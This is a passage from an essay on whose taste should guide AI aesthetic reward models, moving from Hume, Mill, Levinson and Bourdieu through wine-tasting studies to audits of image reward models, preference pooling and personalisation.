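2. People often fail to respond to these qualities, because the qualities are faint or mixed with others, or because they themselves are distracted, inexperienced or biased.
3. Good sense, delicacy, practice, comparison and freedom from prejudice all reduce such failures.
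4. Whether someone has these five advantages is a question of fact, even if people argue about the answer.
5. The joint verdict of people who have all five is therefore the standard of taste.

Delicacy means noticing small ingredients in a mixture. Practice includes returning to the same work, because a first reading is hurried and some showy writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. Judges need comparison because someone who has heard only crude ballads can't tell how crude they are. To be free from prejudice, they must take the position of the author's intended audience. They need good sense to see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose.

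Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key proves that the two men tasted something real, but not that leather or iron makes wine worse. A drinker might notice the leather and enjoy it, and finding the key would give that drinker no reason to change their mind. Hume therefore needs his first premise, that human minds are alike. If they are, anyone who noticed the leather would like the wine less, so the few who do notice it can judge for everyone. But if people enjoy different things, noticing more is only part of judging better.

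Hume thinks general rules of art can vindicate a critic's judgment of a poem, as the key vindicated the tasters' judgment of the wine. The critic points to a rule that the reader already accepts in other cases, then shows that it applies to this poem too. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* points out that Hume never gives a clear example of such a rule. If Sibley was right that a feature's contribution depends on the whole work, simple rules of this kind may be hard to find.

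Hume also accepts that differences in character, or in the customs of their time and country, can lead people to disagree without either side being at fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some people like simplicity and others ornament, and Hume counts this as an innocent difference too. So even on his view, a lay reader who prefers plain prose isn't necessarily a worse judge than an expert who prefers something richer.

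### Who counts as a true judge?

It is circular to identify good judges by their liking for the best works and the best works by good judges' liking for them. The five marks avoid the circle, but someone then has to decide whether a judge has made the right comparisons or is delicate enough. The philosopher Pavel Zahrádka argues that appeals to an ideal critic end in a circle or a regress, or else rest on the practice of a particular social group. Ducasse goes further in *Tastes Cannot Be Disputed*. For him, good taste just means his own taste, or that of people whose taste suits him or whom he wants to resemble. He argues that it has no objective test like the one for whether a tool suits a task.

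Ducasse's objection is weaker against delicacy than against the other marks, because a researcher can test delicacy by adding a little vinegar to some glasses of wine, or a wrong shadow to some pictures, and counting who notices. Passing HPSv3's qualifying test, by contrast, shows only that a rater shares the artists' preferences, not that the rater or the artists notice more.

Hume's other evidence is that some works stay admired. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome, and still did in Paris and London two thousand years later. Fashion or a powerful patron might explain a poet's success in one place, but is unlikely to explain it everywhere. This reasoning resembles the invariance definition of a spurious cue.

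The changes of setting need to be independent, though. Schools, publishers and museums pass the same works from one generation to the next, and Cutting's experiments suggest that repeated contact can itself raise liking. Survival is still some evidence of quality, since many heavily promoted works have disappeared, but it can't help us judge a newly generated picture.

### People who have known both

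John Stuart Mill proposed a simpler qualification in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He said that to find out which of two pleasures is more valuable, we should ask people who have experienced both, because only they are competent to judge. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, it is the better pleasure. Mill had in mind broad kinds of pleasure, such as intellectual and bodily ones, but people often extend his test to art. Someone who knows both greeting-card verse and Emily Dickinson should then decide between them.

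One problem is that people choose whether to become experts. Suppose 1,000 people take a course on difficult poetry, and 200 of them come to prefer it to easy verse. If 90% of those 200 take an advanced class, but only 10% of the other 800 do, the class has 180 people who prefer difficult poetry and 80 who don't. A survey of the class would find that 69% of the best-qualified judges prefer difficult poetry, although only 20% of the people who tried both do.

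Mill's requirement that "all or almost all" agree gives some protection, since 69% falls short. But a stronger tendency to drop out would produce near-unanimity in the same way. A fair test would ask everyone who started the course, including those who left.

Training may also make people worse at enjoying simple work. Hume himself says that a greatly inferior work gives pain to someone used to the best. A critic who winces at a rhyming birthday poem no longer gets a lay reader's pleasure from it, and may not remember that pleasure well. Mill thought that many people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones have lost the capacity for the higher. Experts could likewise lose the capacity for the lower, and then nobody would be well placed to compare the two.

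### Why should a contented reader care?

In 2002 the philosopher Jerrold Levinson argued that Hume's readers had missed the real problem, which is to explain why someone who enjoys simple songs every day should care that true judges, if they exist, prefer Schubert's.

Levinson's answer begins with masterpieces that have pleased people across times and cultures. Ideal critics, his name for Hume's true judges, are the people who can fully appreciate these works. They also know simpler works and would not go back to having only those, so their preferences are evidence that more rewarding experiences are available to the contented listener. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* develops this idea, treating a standard of taste as a way to predict which works will please us most.

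The critics' ranking is evidence about what a listener would enjoy after acquiring the critics' abilities, which may take years, but it is much weaker evidence about what that listener would enjoy now. Someone who wants to learn about music therefore has a good reason to follow the critics, while someone who wants a song for the drive home may not.

Levinson later raised the problem that if ideal critics all prefer the same works, a person who becomes one seems to lose the individual mixture of preferences that Levinson calls an aesthetic personality. He replied that critics would still have different histories, could choose differently among equally good works, and would experience the same work differently. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, objects that histories and experiences aren't preferences, so by Levinson's definition they can't distinguish two aesthetic personalities.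 It is also unclear whether a passing choice between equally good works is part of anyone's personality.

Riggle's *On the Aesthetic Ideal* (2015) argues that individuality is the wrong thing to worry about. Riggle imagines Oliver, who loves Proust, Morandi and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart and Monet. An ideal critic promises him access to all the beauty in the world. Oliver hesitates because the change might end his attachment to works that matter in his life, not because he wants to be unusual. If Riggle is right, a person can understand the critics' offer and have a good aesthetic reason to turn it down. But most casual readers of generated stories probably have no such attachment to them, so the argument is a stronger reason to keep loving a favourite poem than to keep a passing liking for easy prose.

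### Taste as a mark of class

Levinson assumes that critics prefer certain works because those works are more rewarding. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a very different explanation in *Distinction* (1979), drawing on a survey of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s. When asked which subjects would make a beautiful photograph, people with little schooling tended to choose subjects such as a sunset or a first communion. Highly educated people were more likely to say that cabbages or tree bark could make one.

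Bourdieu called the habit of attending to a work's form, apart from its subject or use, the "aesthetic disposition". In a passage that Nehamas (2000) quotes in *Beauty and Judgement*, Bourdieu says that people take educational qualifications as a guarantee of this disposition because qualifications go with a bourgeois background, long schooling or, most often, both. In his account, people with the disposition mistake the result of their upbringing for a natural gift, and use it to set themselves apart from those who lack it.

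Bourdieu's argument casts more doubt on whether experts weigh things correctly than on whether they notice more. Long schooling can teach people to see things that are really there, as it teaches radiologists to find tumours on X-rays. Similarly, a photographer who has learned to spot an inconsistent shadow can spot it whatever their parents earned. But no amount of looking can establish that form matters more than subject, or that a photograph of cabbages deserves as much admiration as one of a first communion.

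Snobbery is a more direct threat to expert judgement. The philosopher Matthew Kieran, who worked on the Kinkade experiment, argued in 2010 that a snob's judgement depends on social facts irrelevant to the work, because the snob wants to feel or seem superior. Since snobbery is common and hard to detect in oneself, people may not know whether their own judgements are justified. Even so, a snob can be right about a work. Patridge's *Aesthetic Snobbery* describes four kinds of snobbery that philosophers have identified, and in one of them the fault lies in the snob's attitude to the judgement.

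Price has a similar effect on wine drinkers. In a study reported in Decanter's *Price more important than taste*, student volunteers liked the cheapest wine best when they tasted blind, and the most expensive when they knew the prices. Blind tasting removes this influence, so it can test whether trained tasters' preferences depend on the label.

### Do trained drinkers like better wine?

Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, analysed about 6,000 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States. The 506 volunteers rated wines costing between $1.65 and $150 as bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers coded from 1 to 4. Neither the tasters nor the servers knew which wine was which. About 12% of the tasters had some wine training, such as a sommelier course. The fitted model gives these average ratings:

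| Price of the wine | Tasters without training | Tasters with training |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.23 | 2.10 |
| $100 | 2.12 | 2.30 |

Untrained tasters liked more expensive wine slightly less, and trained tasters liked it somewhat more. The two groups responded differently to price (p = 0.015), but the evidence that trained tasters preferred more expensive wine is weaker (p = 0.095) and comes from only about 60 people. Price and training together explain about 0.5% of the variation in ratings. About four fifths of the ratings were for wines between $6 and $15, so the study provides little information about expensive bottles.

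Snobbery about price tags alone can't explain the trained tasters' preference for expensive wine, if that preference is real, because they tasted the wines blind. Bourdieu's account could, because a course might teach people to like the flavours that expensive wines tend to have. Goldstein and colleagues also leave open, as with the poetry course, whether training changed people's taste or attracted people who were already different. And price reflects more than quality, since a good rating from the critic Robert Parker could raise the price of a Bordeaux.

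The blind experiment with imitations of famous authors rules out a similar kind of snobbery, because experts could not have judged texts merely by their dislike of machines without recognising which ones a machine had written.

Some earlier experiments by Roman Weil come closer to separating what people notice from what they like. As Goldstein and colleagues describe them, tasters received three glasses, two with the same wine, and had to pick out the odd one. They succeeded 41% of the time when the wines came from a good and a bad year, and 40% when one was a producer's reserve bottling and the other its regular one, compared with the third expected from guessing. Only about half of the tasters who picked correctly preferred the better wine, which cost roughly ten times as much.

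That result is much weaker evidence than it first appears that people can detect the difference and still not prefer the better wine, because most of the successful tasters must have been guessing. If 11.5% of people can tell the two years apart and everyone else guesses, 41% will pick correctly, and only 28% of those will have tasted a difference. Suppose that all of these detectors preferred the good year, while the lucky guessers split evenly. The good year would then win only 64% of the choices, so a result near 50% is still some evidence against the idea that everyone who notices the difference prefers the better wine.

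### Seeing a fault and minding it

Ordinary votes have the same limitation. Suppose people compare two pictures that are identical except that a shadow in one falls the wrong way. The fault lowers that picture's score by one point for anyone who notices it, and 90% of experts notice it but only 20% of lay raters do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, experts choose the correct picture 71% of the time and lay raters choose it 55% of the time.

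Now suppose instead that everyone notices the shadow, but it costs 0.9 points with experts and only 0.2 with lay raters. The votes come out the same, 71% and 55%. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher could point out the shadow to lay raters before they vote:

| Why lay raters disagree with experts | Choose the correct picture, unaided | Choose it once they know about the shadow |
|---|---|---|
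| Most of them miss the fault | 55% | 73% |
| They see it but care less | 55% | 55% |

If the figure rises, the experts' advantage came at least partly from noticing things that others miss. Hume expected this to happen often because he thought many people with only a faint sense of beauty can enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out.

Pointing something out can also change the experience itself. Goldstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people drank beer with added vinegar. Those who learned about the vinegar before tasting rated the beer lower than those who learned about it afterwards. Similarly, raters told about a "wrong" shadow may dislike a picture simply because they expect a fault. A researcher should also warn some raters about a fault that isn't there. If they mark that picture down just as much, the warning lowered the ratings, not the shadow.

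Experts notice more than lay judges do, but how much authority this gives them depends on what the lay judge has claimed. A viewer who calls a picture realistic is mistaken if its shadows are impossible, and a reader who praises a story's plot as original is mistaken if it comes from an old film. An expert who notices the shadows or knows the film can correct these mistakes. But if the reader says only that the story was fun, the borrowed plot doesn't make that false.

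Clichés are a harder case, because a reader may know that "her heart skipped a beat" is a stock phrase and like the sentence anyway. The expert can't tell this reader anything new about the phrase, and they disagree about how much staleness matters.

A defender of Hume could reply that the reader tolerates the cliché only because they haven't read enough good alternatives. That may be true of some readers, and showing them alternatives would test it. If a reader sees a fresher version of the sentence and prefers it, comparison has improved their judgement by their own standards. If they read several and still prefer the stock phrase, the expert can't keep blaming inexperience without assuming that good judges must dislike clichés.

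Staleness also depends on who is reading. A phrase that a critic has seen many times may be new to a twelve-year-old, who can enjoy it without being mistaken. But it won't stay new for long if a language model uses it in every story. Experts' irritation may then be an early sign of what lay readers will feel after more exposure. No study described so far has followed lay readers long enough to show whether they come to view AI prose as experts do.

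Experts have authority over facts about a work and over judgements that depend on those facts. They can also usefully advise anyone who wants to enjoy what experts enjoy. Neither gives them the right to overrule a reader who has noticed a work's clichés, compared it with the alternatives and still likes it.

### Using the notes without the ranking

A developer can use experts' observations without adopting their preferences. An expert might note that a shadow falls the wrong way, that a plot closely follows a known story, or that a phrase is a cliché. The reward could take these notes as extra input and learn from other people's choices how much weight to give each.

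The choices need to come from people who know about the faults. In the example where most lay raters miss the shadow, a reward trained on their unaided votes would learn a penalty of only about 0.2 points. Giving the reward an expert's note about the shadow wouldn't correct this, because most of the votes would still come from people who didn't see it. If lay raters read the notes before voting, the reward could learn the full one-point penalty without any expert having said which picture was better.

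The notes also have to mean something to the people who read them. In another of Weil's experiments, tasters who had picked out the odd glass tried to match a wine critic's descriptions to the wines. About half succeeded, which is no better than guessing. About half of these tasters had probably picked the odd glass by luck, but if the descriptions had worked for the rest, about 75% would have matched them correctly. Any rater can check a note that a lamp on the left should cast a shadow to the right, but a rater who can't find what "lacks inner life" refers to in a story can only take the expert's word for it, even if the note is accurate.

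## Whose taste should a reward encode?

A developer who uses experts only for their notes still has to decide whose choices the reward should learn from. Many make this decision indirectly, by downloading a dataset or recruiting whoever is available.

### What one predictor lets through

LAION used Schuhmann's aesthetic predictor to select the training pictures for the first Stable Diffusion. Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor on three collections: the 1.2 billion web images it had scored 4.5 or higher, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 81,444 mostly modern Western works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. They looked mainly at which images scored at least 6.5, a common cut-off for "high-quality" pictures.

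Web images scored 6.5 or higher more often than expected by chance if their captions mentioned women, and less often if they mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Images with captions mentioning Christians, Hindus or Buddhists also reached that score more often than expected, while those with captions mentioning Jews or Muslims reached it less often. The pictures differ in other ways too, so these results don't show what the predictor responds to. For example, captions that mention women may more often come from fashion photographers, and captions that mention Muslims may more often come from news sites.

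The WikiArt results are easier to interpret, because nearly all the works are flat pictures by artists:

| Works on WikiArt | Number | Share scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 11.7% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.9% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 0.5% |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0% |

The predictor gave a score of at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of cityscapes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso.

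Only 177 of the museum's images scored 6.5 or higher. None came from its Islamic or Egyptian departments, or from the one that covers Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas, so a developer who set the filter at 6.5 would remove every image from those three departments. Taylor and colleagues see this as a bias towards Western taste, but the predictor's tendency to give flat pictures higher scores could explain much of it. No Greek or Roman work reached 6.5 either, and that department had the lowest median score. European sculpture and decorative arts had almost the same median (4.72) as the department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas (4.71). Japanese woodblock prints, which are flat, made up 60 of the 177 images.

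The predictor's training data may explain some of these results. About 60% of its training images came from dpchallenge.com, where members voted on photographs entered in themed contests. The researchers who collected these votes found that contests with themes such as fear drew lower scores, so a frightening picture could score badly because of its subject. They also found that photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional. Schuhmann trained on average scores, so a photograph that half the voters loved and half hated could have the same score as one that everybody found ordinary.

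The rest of the ratings came from far fewer people. Of the 294 AI enthusiasts who rated AI-made images, the 50 most active gave 87% of the ratings. The logos were rated by 18 volunteers. Taylor and colleagues go too far in concluding that the predictor was built to one man's taste, Schuhmann's. He used his own judgement to choose the type of model and how much weight to give each dataset, but the ratings came from other people.

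Those people's ratings are also a poor guide to what viewers like in recent AI pictures. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) had about 200 people rate 5,077 pictures from two recent generators, and tested existing rewards against the ratings of 27 of them. When one of the 27 had rated two pictures differently, the LAION predictor scored the preferred one higher 51% of the time, barely better than chance. HPSv3 did so 64% of the time.

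### More votes from the same people

Other rewards draw on very different groups of raters. HPD v2 collected preferences from 57 contractors, and the second version of Pick-a-Pic collected them from about 5,000 users of a web application. The Arena reward used about 5 million votes from visitors to a public website. More votes reduce random error, but they don't correct for who chooses to vote. Arena's voters are people interested enough in AI to visit a site that compares models. Someone who votes 1,000 times also has as much influence as 1,000 people who each vote once, unless the developer adjusts for it.

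Most of HPSv3's annotators (89%) were aged between 18 and 40. Suppose that 60% of people in this age group prefer the more vivid of two pictures, but only 30% of older people do. A group with HPSv3's age mix would choose the vivid picture 57% of the time. If half of a product's users were over 40, only 45% would prefer the vivid picture.

A developer could correct this by giving older raters' votes more weight, but would need to know the ages of both the raters and the users, which the usual training record doesn't include. The developer would also have to guess in advance which differences matter. Adjusting for age wouldn't correct for a difference between people who enjoy comparing AI models and people who don't.

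### When the majority loses

Even with a perfectly representative group of raters, a pooled reward can rank pictures differently from the majority. Suppose that everyone ranks three versions of a picture. Of the raters, 55% put vivid first, natural second and drab last, and the other 45% put natural first, drab second and vivid last. If they vote on each pair, the results are:

| Version | Against vivid | Against natural | Against drab | Total |
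|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| Natural | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| Drab | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

A majority prefers vivid to each alternative, but natural gets the most votes in total because everyone prefers it to drab. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to these votes puts natural about 0.53 points above vivid. It therefore predicts that natural will win 63% of comparisons between the two, but natural actually wins 45%.

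Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this holds in general. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward, such as who is voting. When hidden context exists, a Bradley–Terry reward ranks the options by their average chance of winning against the others, which is the same ranking that the Borda count, a well-known voting rule, produces. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward that can give each option any score, and real rewards only approximate these conditions.

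Including a picture that nobody likes best can therefore change which of two others scores higher. Nobody ranks the drab picture first, but if the developer leaves it out of the data, the vivid one's score rises above the natural one's. A real dataset could contain many drab pictures only because an old generator made them.

Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who like vivid pretended to prefer drab to natural, natural's total would fall to 0.90 and vivid would win with 1.10. This requires coordination, so it is a bigger danger on a public voting site than among paid annotators who never see the results.

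A developer who wants to avoid pictures that many people dislike may prefer the Borda ranking to the majority's, because everyone ranks natural first or second, while 45% rank vivid last.

In other cases, a pooled reward neglects a minority with much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poor students, while the few poor students need that information badly. The comparisons record which answer each student preferred but not how much it mattered, so the reward favours leaving the grants out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit.

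One proposed reward estimates a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that something hidden, such as a division between groups of raters, is affecting the votes. In one test, half the raters had judged which chatbot answers were more helpful and the other half which were less harmful, but the reward wasn't given the question each rater had answered. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness votes alone and 77% for the harmlessness votes, but only 53% for the mixture. The method can detect a disagreement without identifying who disagrees, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it.

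### The average of two tastes

Pooling can also favour a picture that is nobody's favourite. Suppose that saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for the strongest colour a screen can show. Half the raters like 0.2 best and half like 0.8, and their liking falls with the square of the distance, as in the earlier colour example. The average of their ratings at saturation s is

½ × [−5(s − 0.2)² − 5(s − 0.8)²] = −5(s − 0.5)² − 0.45

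This peaks at 0.5, which nobody likes best.

Pairwise votes can produce the same compromise, depending on how raters choose. If each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with these curves, a reward fitted to votes on evenly spread saturations also peaks at 0.5. But if raters always choose the picture closer to their favourite, however small the difference, the reward has two equal peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. Pooled votes are therefore more likely to produce a compromise when people's preferences are weak or their choices are inconsistent.

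In this example the compromise is reasonable if the generator can make only one picture. A picture at 0.5 scores 0.45 points below each person's favourite. A picture at 0.2 would suit one group perfectly but score 1.8 points below the other group's favourite, an average loss of 0.9.

Krea, the company behind Krea 2, argued in 2025 that such compromises are bad for aesthetic training. Its example was one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. Data from either person could teach a model one style well, but a model trained on the mixture would satisfy neither. Krea accepts that large and varied data help with lettering, anatomy and following the prompt, where there is a right answer. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) cite Krea's argument in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* to support their case against a universal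 standard.

Whether Krea is right depends on whether people with different tastes would accept a compromise. People who like a saturation of 0.2 or 0.8 can tolerate 0.5, but a picture halfway between a fashion photograph and a line drawing may be worse for both users than either style. Krea's example also leaves out the prompt. A reward that takes the prompt as input can learn to favour photographs for fashion photography prompts and drawings for prompts that ask for a drawing. The problem remains for prompts that don't mention a style.

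For Krea 2, Lee and colleagues collected all their human preference annotations in house, from people who knew the model's strengths and weaknesses. They still trained a single "general aesthetic" reward with the Bradley–Terry objective. If these annotators have different tastes, that reward pools them too, though from a smaller group whose members are probably more alike.

Avoiding the public's votes doesn't guarantee variety either. Lee and colleagues also trained a language model to expand users' short prompts into detailed ones, and rewarded it for the quality of the resulting pictures. The model could learn to write prompts in one safe, high-scoring style, so they had to reward variety throughout training. When they made that reward too small, the results quickly became less varied again.

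Krea has a commercial interest in this debate, since a distinctive look helps to sell its models. It advertises Krea 2 as "the most aesthetic open-source image model available", which is hard to reconcile with the view that no single standard can rank models. However, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announcement, Krea's earlier model did well in human preference tests, so a small team's taste can be popular.

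### Asking for an ugly picture

When a prompt states a taste, a reward should follow that taste, even if most people wouldn't like the result. Guo and colleagues tested this with what they call anti-aesthetic images, for which users deliberately request features that most people dislike.

They took 300 captions of everyday scenes and had an AI model rewrite each one to ask for qualities such as blur, darkness or clashing colours. Ten generators each made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. The AI model then judged which of the two better fitted the rewritten caption, and its judgements agreed closely with people's. Finally, the researchers gave several rewards the rewritten caption and both pictures:

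| Model | Gave the better-fitting picture the higher score |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 97% |
| CLIP | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| First version of HPS | 84% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| MPS | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

BLIP, like CLIP, matches pictures with captions and was not trained on people's preferences. Researchers built some of the rewards from these two models, so difficulty understanding the captions can't easily explain the lower scores.

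The differences between the rewards are consistent with their raters' tasks. Pick-a-Pic users judged pictures made from their own prompts, so a picture that ignored the prompt would often lose. HPD v2's instructions put appeal before matching the prompt. Ma and colleagues told HPSv3's annotators to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together, not just how well the picture matched the text. Guo and colleagues also blame HPSv3's data selection, because keeping only pairs on which annotators agreed removes the cases where unconventional tastes would show. The rewards differ in other ways too, so neither explanation is certain.

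In a second test, the researchers collected 2,928 real photographs with deliberate features such as blur, grain or extreme exposure. For each one, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject from a caption that left out the style. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, even when the caption it was given described the style. That is a very large gap, since its scores usually fall between about 0 and 15. For photographs imitating worn or faulty film, the gap was 13.2 points.

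This comparison exaggerates the penalty if HPSv3 also favours AI-made pictures over photographs in general. Guo and colleagues found a much larger gap in this comparison than between two AI-made pictures, and suggest that even deliberately ugly AI pictures keep some polish. They say the gap is still large when both pictures come from generators without that polish.

Their comparisons with famous art are weaker evidence. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 points, while attractive AI pictures often score between 10 and 15. But training a reward on pairs of pictures made for the same prompt does little to put scores for different prompts on a common scale. If a painting scores lower than a picture of something else, that doesn't show which would score higher for the same prompt.

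In a cleaner test, the researchers made an image of a happy face, then edited it to look sad, angry or afraid while trying to keep everything else the same. When the caption asked for anger, HPSv3 gave the angry face the higher score only 19% of the time. It did better for fear (32%) and sadness (44%). HPSv2 scored the correct face higher 70% of the time for anger, 64% for fear and 88% for sadness, so the bias against negative emotion is much stronger in some rewards than in others.

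Generators trained on such rewards can stop following requests of this kind. The table gives each generator's average HPSv3 score for its ordinary pictures and its anti-aesthetic ones. The researchers scored both against the original captions, so a large drop usually means that the generator followed the request:

| Generator | Ordinary picture | Anti-aesthetic picture |
|---|---|---|
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 |
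| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Flux Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux is Flux Dev trained further on HPSv2.1 and a caption-matching score. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the anti-aesthetic request fitted that request no better than its ordinary picture did. Google's Nano Banana made ordinary pictures that scored nearly as high as DanceFlux's but changed them drastically on request, so a generator can make attractive pictures by default and still follow anti-aesthetic requests.

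Flux Krea, trained on its team's taste, followed anti-aesthetic requests better than the other Flux models. This supports Krea's approach, but Guo and colleagues point out that it also started from a version of Flux with less preference training. They report in a conference poster that DanceFlux also softened socially critical scenes, such as a masked child beside a polluted river. HPSv3 favoured DanceFlux's version over Flux Krea's in all 20 pairs.

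### Majorities and experts

When a prompt doesn't state a taste, such as "a lake at dawn", and the developer knows nothing else about the person, the style most people like is the best guess. A developer who wants a reward to follow the majority should check that it does, since a pooled reward may follow the Borda count instead.

The main objection is that training can turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform output, as it did with the jokes. Suppose 60% of people prefer style A and 40% prefer style B, and the generator initially produces each equally often. With the drift penalty's β at 0.1, training on a Bradley–Terry reward would make it produce A 98% of the time. People who prefer B would then almost never get it unless they knew how to ask for it.

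The developer could instead make the generator produce A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The average user would then get their preferred style on 52% of requests, compared with 60% if everyone always got A. So the majority's total satisfaction falls, but no group is permanently left out.

Relying on experts would avoid some of the public's quick judgements, and experts have a claim to authority over facts about a work. But a developer still has to choose which experts. The photographers on dpchallenge.com knew much more about photography than most people, yet a predictor trained largely on their votes scores Cortès far above Picasso, which few art historians would do. HPSv3's annotators had to show that they agreed with professional artists, but HPSv3 is the worst of the tested rewards at recognising deliberately unattractive work.

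Expert taste is easier to justify when users choose it. Someone who wants pictures in the style of a particular studio can pick a model trained on that studio's judgements, and someone who dislikes that style can use another model. This protects variety only if developers offer models that encode substantially different tastes, which won't happen if they train them all on the same few public datasets.

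### A reward for each person

If people's tastes differ, the most direct approach is to learn each user's taste separately, but a single person supplies very little data. Suppose someone chooses the more vivid picture 60% of the time. After 25 choices, the standard error is about ten percentage points, so the developer can't confidently distinguish this preference from indifference. Halving the error takes about 100 choices in total, and colour is only one of many features the developer has to learn about.

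Researchers therefore combine a user's choices with other information. *Personalize at Test Time* describes a method that scores each picture with several existing rewards and learns how much weight each should have for a particular user. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the scores, the user's reward is

r_user = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …

The method estimates only a few weights, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, for each person instead of training a whole network. In one test it predicted simulated users' choices better than the best single reward. But the researchers generated those choices with the same kind of weighted sum, so the test shows that the method can recover such weights, not that real tastes have this form. The method also can't represent a preference that none of the existing rewards measures.

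Maerten and colleagues instead use information from similar people. Their model learns a list of numbers for each person in its training data to represent that person's taste. When a new user rates a few pictures, the model combines the lists of the people whose highly rated pictures look most like the new user's. It also uses information such as age, gender and nationality.

When Maerten and colleagues tested the model on the 27 people it had not been trained on, it predicted which of two pictures each person preferred 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. This two-point gain is uncertain with so few people, and it may come partly from training on similar pictures and on ratings from the same platform, which HPSv3 didn't have. But they also report that people preferred pictures optimised for them to pictures optimised for others, which is more direct evidence that the model learned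 something personal.

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) proposes PIGReward, a reward that explains its judgements. A vision-language model, which processes pictures and text, first writes why a user probably preferred certain pictures in the past. A second model turns these explanations into criteria for that user, such as mood or simplicity, and scores new pictures on each one.

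The PIGReward paper presents its method as more accurate than pooled rewards, but some of its figures for those rewards are hard to believe. On Pick-a-Pic pairs without ties, the researchers report that HPSv2 chose correctly only 6.65% of the time. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and reversing HPSv2's choices would make it right about 93% of the time. An error in how they handled the scores or the ties is more likely than a reward that bad. They also report about 51% accuracy for PickScore with ties included, far below the 70.5% that Kirstain and colleagues found on their own test. These results are therefore poor evidence that pooled rewards can't predict individual choices.

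Personalisation also raises objections that better accuracy wouldn't answer. A model that uses gender and nationality may give a woman from Japan what it predicts Japanese women like, whatever her own taste. Someone making a poster or a wedding invitation may care more about other people's taste than about their own. And a user who only sees pictures that match their past choices is less likely to discover something new, which could narrow their taste further if familiarity increases liking.

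Personal rewards may still become the best option for people who use a generator often and want it to remember their preferences. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, this is Krea's long-term aim. But the developer still needs a default for first-time users.

### A default that gives way

The most defensible default is to follow the user's preference when they have expressed one and popular taste otherwise. Guo and colleagues accept that an average taste exists statistically and that a system may use it by default, as long as explicit requests can override it.

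This answer fits what we can learn from pooled votes. Most people prefer sharp photographs, so someone who asks for "a photo of my street" probably wants a sharp one, but that is no reason to sharpen a picture for someone who asked for blur.

A developer can put this into practice by checking whether a picture meets the request separately from judging its appeal. Lee and colleagues at Krea break each prompt into requirements that an AI judge can verify, then score the picture on them alongside the aesthetic reward. But if the developer adds the two scores, a large gain in appeal can still outweigh a missed requirement. It would be safer to compare appeal only among pictures that meet the request, which reverses the priority in HPD v2's instructions.

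But prompts often imply a taste without stating it. Someone who asks for "my grandfather's last winter" probably doesn't want bright colours and a smile, though the prompt doesn't rule them out. Many users also can't describe the style they want, though they would recognise it. Krea 2 lets them supply reference pictures, which helps people who already have an example.

A more serious objection is that many people will accept the first reasonable picture, so the default taste will appear in most of what they make and share. Guo and colleagues worry about what they call reversed alignment, in which users gradually adapt to the model's taste instead of the model adapting to theirs. They don't show that this has happened, but it is plausible because repeated exposure can change people's taste. A rule that lets people override the default gives much more protection to those who know what they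 want than to those who don't.

Showing users several different pictures would reduce this problem. In the earlier example, a generator that made one picture at a saturation of 0.2 and another at 0.8 would give everyone their favourite, which no single picture could do. Users wouldn't have to describe their taste or even be aware of it. Each choice would also give the developer some evidence of that person's taste, which a personal reward could use next time.

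## Can a real preference still be spurious?

A sceptic might say that much of the worry about spurious cues in taste rests on a mistake:

1. In matters of taste, for a work to be good is just for people to like it.
2. Raters liked the feature.
3. So a reward that favours the feature can't be in error.

The argument doesn't apply to a feature that merely accompanies what people like. In the earlier example of the generator with a vivid style, nobody's choice depended on colour, so the second premise is false. But the argument seems to apply to features that cause people's choices, such as easy sentences and attractive faces. If the argument is sound, a developer who removes one of these from a reward is only replacing the raters' taste with their own.

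Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too strong, because a reward can still push a popular feature, such as saturation, past the level people like. A careful sceptic would claim only that a reward is right to favour a feature as much as raters did.

### Liked by whom, when and knowing what?

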